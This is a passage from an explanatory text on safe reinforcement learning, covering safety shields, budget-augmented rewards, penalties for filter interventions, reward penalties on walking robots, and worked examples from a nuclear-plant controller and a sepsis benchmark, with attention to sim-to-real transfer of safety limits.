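The shield had the lower violation rate on all three tasks but earned less reward. On the harder Point task, the difference in violations was smaller than the spread between runs. The agents received only camera images, and the shield relied on a learned model, so it couldn't rule out violations. It also used a fixed risk budget of 0.01 per step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no useful bound on the risk of a violation during an episode.

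### A safety budget the robot can see

Sauté RL, which aims to keep the total cost of every episode under a cap, works through the reward instead of a filter. It adds the remaining safety budget z to the robot's observations. Without discounting, the rules are:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

r̃ₜ = rₜ if zₜ₊₁ ≥ 0, and −n otherwise

The robot starts with a cost budget of d and earns its normal reward until the budget runs out. After that, every step brings a penalty of n. The policy observes the remaining budget, z, so it can cut through a hazard when 20 units remain and take a detour when only one is left. A policy trained with an ordinary fixed penalty doesn't observe the cost it has already accumulated, so it may act the same way in both cases.

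In theory, this gives safety with probability 1. Running out of budget becomes a failure that the robot can avoid, and in that case a large enough penalty can replace a constraint. During training, though, nothing stops the robot from exceeding the budget, and PPO has to learn from the penalty. The PPO version usually failed to stay within the limit in CRAX, and Tomilin and colleagues found that its average cost exceeded the limit in 11 of 18 settings in HASARD. On the first level of the cave task, its cost was 424 against a limit of 50.

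Tomilin and colleagues describe the strict versions of the HASARD tasks, in which any violation has immediate consequences, as "hard constraint" environments. They intend these environments for applications such as controlling a nuclear reactor, where there is no margin for error. But the environments make the consequences of a violation more severe without preventing it, which is why fixed-penalty PPO could still jump in the cave.

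### What filters cost

A filter can reduce return by blocking actions that would have been safe, as the braking filter does when it assumes a slippery road. It also takes time to compute. Theile and colleagues measured the following on the robot arm, using a graphics processor for each decision:

| Method | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.6 hours | 0.87 ms |
| PPO with projection | 23.5 hours | 7.17 ms |
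| PPO with action mapping | 16.8 hours | 1.45 ms |

The projection's 7-millisecond delay hardly mattered for the arm, which made a decision every half second. The two-legged robot in CRAX acts every 8 milliseconds, so the same projection would take up most of the time between actions. Other filters take less computation. Ascari and colleagues' shield added almost nothing to training time when they trained its critic beforehand, and 36 to 77 percent when the critic learned during training. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield roughly doubled the running time of DreamerV3.

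A policy can also come to rely on its filter. If the car always brakes in time whatever the policy proposes, PPO gets little training signal for braking. Theile and colleagues saw something similar with the aircraft, where the agent with projection chose actions that headed straight at each target and the filter pushed it around the obstacles. Such a policy may be dangerous if the filter fails or an engineer removes it.

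### Penalizing interventions

The designer can discourage this reliance by combining the two approaches. The filter enforces safety, and PPO also pays a penalty whenever the filter changes an action:

r̃ₜ = rₜ − ρ·‖a_executed − a_PPO‖

If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s², the correction is 4.5 m/s² and the penalty is 4.5ρ. A simpler version applies the same penalty to every intervention. Both versions penalize the policy before the car hits anything, so PPO can learn from near misses.

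The weight ρ still needs tuning, but a poor choice no longer causes collisions as long as the filter's assumptions hold. If ρ is too small, the policy keeps relying on the filter, and if it is too large, the robot may become too cautious.

PPO's random variation in commands also affects how often the filter intervenes. Suppose the permitted limit is −2.5 m/s² and the policy draws its commands from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the distribution is centered on the limit, the filter intervenes half the time. Centering it on −3.5 m/s² reduces this to about 2 percent. The penalty therefore encourages a margin during training, which may be larger than necessary once the random variation is switched off.

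*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this penalty in a benchmark of ways to combine filters with learning. It pairs several methods of changing an action, including projection and a fail-safe backup, with four ways of training on the result. The learner can ignore the change, receive a penalty for it, train on the safe action that the robot executed, or do both of the last two. Training on the executed action is awkward for PPO because its update assumes that the policy drew the action. A penalty avoids this problem because PPO still trains on the action that the policy proposed, and only the reward changes.

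Goodall and Belardinelli use a related correction in their tabular method. They found that a learner can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high rewards, so they assign a value of zero to every action that the shield rejects. This removes the need to choose a penalty weight, but their theorem assumes that ordinary rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a rejected action could have a higher value than a safe one, for the same reason that a robot with a negative expected return may learn to crash.

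## How are penalties used on real robots and industrial plants?

Engineers who build walking robots often train the controller in a simulator, with penalties in the reward, and then copy the finished policy to the robot. Falls during training don't damage the robot, which removes one of the main reasons for using a safety filter.

Penalties also fit the available software. Common toolkits let an engineer build a reward from small weighted functions, and PPO receives only their sum. *MO-Playground* (2026), a toolkit for training with several objectives, lists the robot toolkit MuJoCo Playground as supporting only one objective. Adding a penalty there probably takes a few lines of code, while a separate cost signal also requires changes to the training algorithm. For planning and scheduling, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) reports that the earlier OR-Gym handled violations by ending episodes early or penalizing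 the reward. SafeOR-Gym adds explicit costs.

### A walking robot trained in minutes

In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) describe a four-step recipe: simulate the robot, write a reward for the desired behavior, train a policy and run it on the real robot. One of their robots was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with three joints per leg. It had to follow joystick commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. They first trained it on flat ground with a restricted range of commands, which took less than five minutes on two graphics cards, and then on rough ground with a wider range.

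Short runs matter because the reward usually needs several revisions. Zakka and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is good at finding policies that earn reward, but these policies often behave irregularly in unexpected ways, so the engineer changes the reward and trains again. At five minutes per run, the 54-run search described earlier would take four and a half hours.

Rewards for walking robots typically combine a bonus for matching the commanded speed with penalties such as these:

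| The robot pays for | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Falling, or touching the ground with its body | Safety |
| Moving a joint close to the end of its range | Protecting the hardware |
| Using large motor torques | Less heat, wear and energy use |
| Changing its commands abruptly | Smooth motion |
| Letting its feet slide | A steadier gait |

Some penalty terms make a robot's motion both safer and smoother. Abrupt commands may be harmless in a simulator but shake a real robot's gears. Zakka and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on its front or hind legs while keeping motor torque low. For a robot hand that turns a cube, they gradually increased the penalty on excessive commands, much like the rising penalty schedules described earlier.

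A torque penalty mainly controls average effort, so it gives little protection against a short overload. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.0002 times the sum of the squared torques from the reward at every step. If twelve motors each deliver 10 newton-meters, the penalty is 0.24 per step. If one motor jumps to 40 newton-meters for a single step, the penalty rises by 0.3 for that step. Over a 1,000-step episode with a reward of up to 1 per step, that increase would barely affect what PPO learns, although a spike like that might strip a gear.

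The robot therefore needs other protection. Zakka and colleagues randomly varied the simulated robot's physical properties and sensor noise, a technique called domain randomization, so that the policy couldn't rely on one exact version of the robot. They also trained a separate policy to get the Go1 back on its feet after a fall. These measures make falls less likely or less serious but, unlike a safety filter, they don't check each command.

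### What the hardware tests measured

The Go1 policies worked on the real robot without further training. The robot walked on grass and concrete, and in one demonstration it recovered from a kick while moving at about 2 meters per second. Three humanoid robots also followed joystick commands indoors. Zakka and colleagues describe these walking tests in general terms and with videos. For a robot hand and a robot arm, they counted successes:

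| Task on the real machine | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand turns a cube to a series of positions | 10 | 1 to 27 turns before failure, median 3.5 |
| Arm turns a block | 35 | 86% succeeded |
| Arm lifts a small block, guided by a camera | 12 | All succeeded |

These figures measure success at the task, so they don't show how often a motor exceeded its safe torque or the arm pressed too hard. The samples are also small. After 12 successes in 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

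The hand's index finger and thumb sometimes locked together, which the team attributed to flexing in the low-cost hardware. The simulation may not have captured this flexing, and a penalty can't teach a policy to avoid a failure that never happens in the simulator.

Newer versions of the toolkit may make such tests easier to repeat. Version 1.0 of *MuJoCo Playground* (Tabanpour, Howell and colleagues, 2026) separates the code for the robot and its sensors from the code for the task.

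### Limits instead of weights

Kim and colleagues, in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), tried to replace most of the penalties on legged robots with two types of constraint. One limits how often an undesirable event happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and the other limits the average of a physical quantity. They then had to tune only one reward coefficient. They trained controllers for several legged robots and tested them in simulation and on hardware.

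Setting limits instead of penalty weights mainly makes the designer's job easier. A motor's data sheet may list a maximum torque, but it can't list a penalty weight. For a different robot, the designer can take the new torque limit from that robot's data sheet. Both types of constraint still control only averages.

*Constraints as Terminations* (2024), by Chane-Sane and colleagues, needs only a small change to PPO. When the robot violates a constraint, it loses its future reward with some probability, which is higher for larger violations. If the critic predicts 40 units of future reward, γ is 0.99 and the probability is 0.1, the expected loss is 3.96 units. Doubling every reward also doubles this loss, so the designer doesn't have to retune the penalty when the reward units change. The method needs future rewards to be positive, because losing negative rewards would encourage violations.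 Chane-Sane and colleagues tested it on a real four-legged robot called Solo.

The designer still has to choose the limits and the maximum termination probabilities. Training can still be unreliable when limits replace weights. PPO-EAL, for example, met its joint limits with only some seeds.

### Changing the output of a nuclear plant

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) compared learned multipliers with several fixed weights in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. They modeled a 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The controller had to follow changes in electricity demand, including reductions in power of up to 50 percent.

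Conventional feedback controllers kept temperatures steady in the reactor's main cooling loop, but temperatures in the second loop, which carried heat to a steam generator, drifted whenever the power changed. Repeated temperature swings can wear out components, so Sun and colleagues set a minimum temperature where the second loop enters the heat exchanger between the loops and a maximum where it leaves. These limits are for routine operation, and the reactor design has a separate passive system to help cool the reactor vessel in an accident.

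The PPO policy chose the power setting, and the feedback controllers then adjusted the reactor and the pumps. The policy's reward was the negative squared difference between demand and output, minus a penalty for each temperature limit it broke. In the version with learned multipliers, the penalty weights started at zero and could only rise. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to stop the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behavior. They trained the policy on 21,600 simulated episodes and tested it on 30 others.

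| Penalty weight | Share of time in violation | Steps in violation per 2,250-step episode | Reward minus number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.98% | 832 | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.23% | 208 | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | 9 | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | 7 | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | 11 | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | 3 | −252 |

Fixed penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2 were too small, but weights of 0.3 and above removed almost all the violations, so a search over these five weights would have found a good policy. The learned multipliers still had the fewest violations and reached a suitable weight in one run.

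The learned multipliers beat the best fixed weight, 0.4, by only 0.18 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The published comparison doesn't give the spread between training runs. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 also increased the violation rate by 0.16 points, although in theory it can't increase the best policy's violations.

The type of network made a much larger difference. With learned multipliers and a network that remembers earlier states, the policy broke the limits 8 percent of the time. The 0.15 percent result came from a simpler network that used only the current state.

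Sun and colleagues wanted a high probability of completing an episode without a violation. To make this trainable, they limited the expected number of violations instead, but an average of three violating steps per episode is too high to guarantee that any episode is free of violations. The 0.15 percent violation rate could mean a few violating steps in every test episode, or about 100 in one episode and none in the other 29.

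They also compared the policy with a reference governor, a conventional component that adjusts a requested setting to keep a machine within its limits. In the example they plotted, the inlet temperature fell slightly below the minimum with the governor but stayed above it with the PPO policy.

### From one simulator to another

All these tests used a simplified model of the plant, because the full simulator takes days to compute one power change. Sun and colleagues later trained a new policy with shorter time steps and ran it in the full simulator, with a limit on how fast its commands could change.

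The policy followed demand until the inlet temperature approached its limit. Its commands then began to oscillate and made other parts of the simulated plant unstable. The team thinks this happened because the simplified model had learned only from smooth power changes. In the full simulator, a sharp adjustment to the reactor can change its power exponentially. The policy behaved worst near the safety limit, where it had to depart from the smooth demand curve.

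*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, shows a different problem with transfer. It simulates patients using hospital records of people with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The controller chooses oxygen, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward favors lower organ-failure scores and penalizes the blood-pressure drugs.

PPO-Lagrangian also had a limit on safety violations, including high blood lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The table shows the average share of a 96-hour treatment in which lactate stayed below the safety threshold, for 70 test patients and a fixed treatment schedule.

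| Simulator used in training | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| The test patient's own | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Built from similar patients | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Built from a broad group of patients | 89.6% | 90.8% |

When the controller trained on the patient it would later treat, the constraint cut unsafe time from 8.6 hours to 2.2. Most of this benefit disappeared for a patient outside the training data. In a second test with 15 patients, the constraint raised the safe share from 78.6 to 92.6 percent when the controller trained on the patient's own simulator. When it trained on a broad group instead, the safe share was 73.4 percent for PPO and 65.5 percent for PPO-Lagrangian.

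Results varied widely between patients, so small differences between the averages in the table mean little. Ordinary PPO also had no direct penalty for lactate, so the experiment doesn't compare a fixed safety penalty with a constraint. Its drug penalty may have helped limit lactate indirectly, since the blood-pressure drugs tend to raise lactate in the simulator's equations.

Another possible weakness is that PPO-Lagrangian counted violations only at its 20 treatment decisions, which were 4.8 hours apart on the fixed schedule, so it could miss a rise and fall in lactate between them. Wang and colleagues measured the whole period in their tests and found no consistent safety advantage for the constrained policies trained on groups. They also caution against using the benchmark for direct claims about real treatment.

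### Why a simulated limit may not hold on the machine

An average cost measured in a simulator depends on the simulator's physics as well as the policy. Suppose the torque in a joint follows a bell curve across steps, and the safety threshold is two standard deviations above the average. The robot exceeds the threshold in about 23 of 1,000 steps, which is within a limit of 25. If extra friction in the real joint raises the average torque by half a standard deviation, the count rises to about 67.

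Methods that use the whole cost allowance are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian finished several tasks with costs between 24 and 25, leaving almost no room for differences between the simulator and a real machine. A fixed penalty larger than necessary lowers reward in simulation but may leave a useful margin on hardware. With PPO-Lagrangian, the designer can create a margin by setting a stricter limit during training. In the torque example, the limit in the simulator would have to be about 7 to keep the real robot's cost within 25.

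Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose that at each step there is at most 1 chance in 10,000 that the machine does something the simulator would not have predicted. The probability that the machine and the simulator have diverged by step t is then at most t/10,000. In the worst case, every step after they diverge is unsafe, which adds about 50 units of cost on average over 1,000 steps. A simulated cost of 25 then guarantees only that the real cost is at most about 75. A good controller will usually do much better because it can correct small disturbances, but the simulated average alone doesn't prove that it will.

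Domain randomization reduces the risk that the policy depends on one wrong model, but it also averages the cost over many simulated versions of the robot, which can hide a high cost on one of them. If the policy has a cost of 10 on nine out of ten versions and 150 on the tenth, its average cost is 24, just under the limit of 25. An engineer whose robot resembles the tenth version will see a cost six times the limit in a typical episode. Checking the cost on each version separately would reveal the problem before transfer to the real robot.

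The engineer then has to measure the same cost on the real machine, as Ding and colleagues did in part by recording contact forces on their gear-fitting arm. The average cost can be fairly quick to check. If the robot's measured cost averages 20 per episode with a standard deviation of 40, about 170 episodes are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the true average is below 25. At 20 seconds per episode, that takes about an hour. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of episodes end in a serious failure takes about 300 episodes without a serious failure, and any failure during testing may break the robot.
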